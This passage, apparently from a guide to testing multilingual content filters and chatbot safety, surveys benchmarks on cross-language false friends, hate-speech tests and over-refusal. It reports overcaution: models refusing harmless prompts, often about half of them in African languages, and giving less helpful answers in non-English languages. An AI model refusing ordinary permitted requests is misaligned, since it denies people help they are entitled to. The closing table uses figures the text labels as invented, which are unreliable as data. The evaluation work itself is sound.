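*Thank You, Stingray* (Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces StingrayBench, the test set closest to the problem of cross-language collisions. The title comes from *selamat pagi*, which means "good morning" in Indonesian but could be read as "thank you, stingray" in Tagalog. StingrayBench has 446 items based on false friends and 259 based on words with the same meaning in both languages. It covers English–German, Chinese–Japanese, Indonesian–Malay and Indonesian–Tagalog. For each false friend, native speakers wrote a natural sentence in one language, then translated it into the other but kept the word, even though it makes no sense there.

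A developer could run word lists over the natural sentences but should leave out the forced ones, which nobody would write. The set's main gap is that its words were not chosen for being offensive in one of the languages, so a list might match almost none of them. The same method would work well for a new set. Someone could take each entry on an English list, find the languages in which it is an ordinary word, and ask a native speaker of each to write a few natural sentences with it.

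*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) describes 36,582 short test cases in ten languages. Of these, 11,071 are not hateful, including positive statements about minorities and replies that quote hate speech to condemn it. When Röttger and colleagues tested a model trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese on these cases, it correctly classified only 10% of the Arabic replies that quoted hate speech, compared with 61% of the Polish ones.

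The set leaves out two of the cases that word lists handle worst, reclaimed slurs and slurs that also have a harmless meaning, because most of the ten languages had no direct equivalents for the English examples. Each language appears in only one variety, such as Egyptian Arabic or Brazilian Portuguese. Templates produced 89% of the cases, so one ambiguous word can cause many identical errors. Some "non-hateful" cases contain profanity, and a list meant to catch swearing would be right to flag them. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a related set for Hindi, adds six types of multilingual test, and every model tested did very poorly on them.

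For chatbots, researchers measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 8,400 such requests in English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Spanish and Japanese. A language model wrote toxic prompts directly in each language and rewrote them to be harmless. The researchers kept the prompts closest to the boundary between what models accept and what they refuse. The set is useful for comparing models, but its refusal rates are a poor guide to how often models refuse harmless requests in ordinary use, and it covers only languages with plenty of training data.

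*TukaBench* (2026) covers some of the missing languages. It tested models on harmless prompts in English and six African languages, and the models often refused about half of them. *TukaBench* counted off-target or incoherent answers separately and found them more common in the African languages than in English. A test that counted only refusals would have recorded those answers as successes.

A model can also give a worse answer without refusing. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four safety-trained models with altered versions whose refusal mechanism had been disabled. Both versions responded to harmless but sensitive-looking prompts in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and another model judged which response was more helpful. Safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in the other languages than in English. Extra refusals explained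 most of this gap on the hardest of the three prompt sets but little of it on the other two, where the safety-trained models' answers tended to be less practical or less complete.

Comparing a system with its safety measure on and off is a good design for any tool, because it separates the harm the measure does from the model's general weakness in a language. This study's specific results are less certain, because it used only 300 prompts per language and a model as the judge.

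Yoon and colleagues translated English prompts, so their test would rarely include a collision. Refusals in any of these tests could also have causes other than a particular word. To check whether a word is responsible, a developer could replace it with a harmless synonym and rerun the test. If a classifier flags *Filmen är slut* ("The film is over") but passes *Filmen är över*, which means the same, the word *slut* is the likely cause. This would work even on a commercial service whose decision process is not public.

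### One table for each tool

The results of all four steps fit in one table, with a column for each language or dialect and separate columns for formal and informal text. This example uses invented figures:

| | Danish, news | Danish, social media | Faroese, news | African American English, social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts tested | 100,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 195 (0.195%) | 90 (0.45%) | 0 | 120 (1.2%) |
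| Plausible range (95%) | 0.17% to 0.22% | 0.37% to 0.55% | Up to 0.15% | 1.0% to 1.4% |
| Text sent to another language's list | 5% | 12% | 30% | 1% |
| False alarms caused by that text | 51% | 70% | None | 2% |
| Entry causing most false alarms | *slut* | *slut* | None | A reclaimed slur |
| Harmful texts caught | 60% | 45% | 4% | 70% |
| Removed texts judged harmless | 152 of 400 | 220 of 400 | Too few removed | 180 of 400 |
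| Reference sentences blocked by the token ban | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Quality lost in translations the ban altered | 12 points | 15 points | Not tested | Not tested |

Faroese has no false alarms in this example because its list matches almost nothing, as the row for harmful texts caught shows. The two Danish columns show why an average for the whole language would mislead people who mostly write on social media. A developer with no data for a language should still give it a column marked "not tested", so that readers can see the gap.
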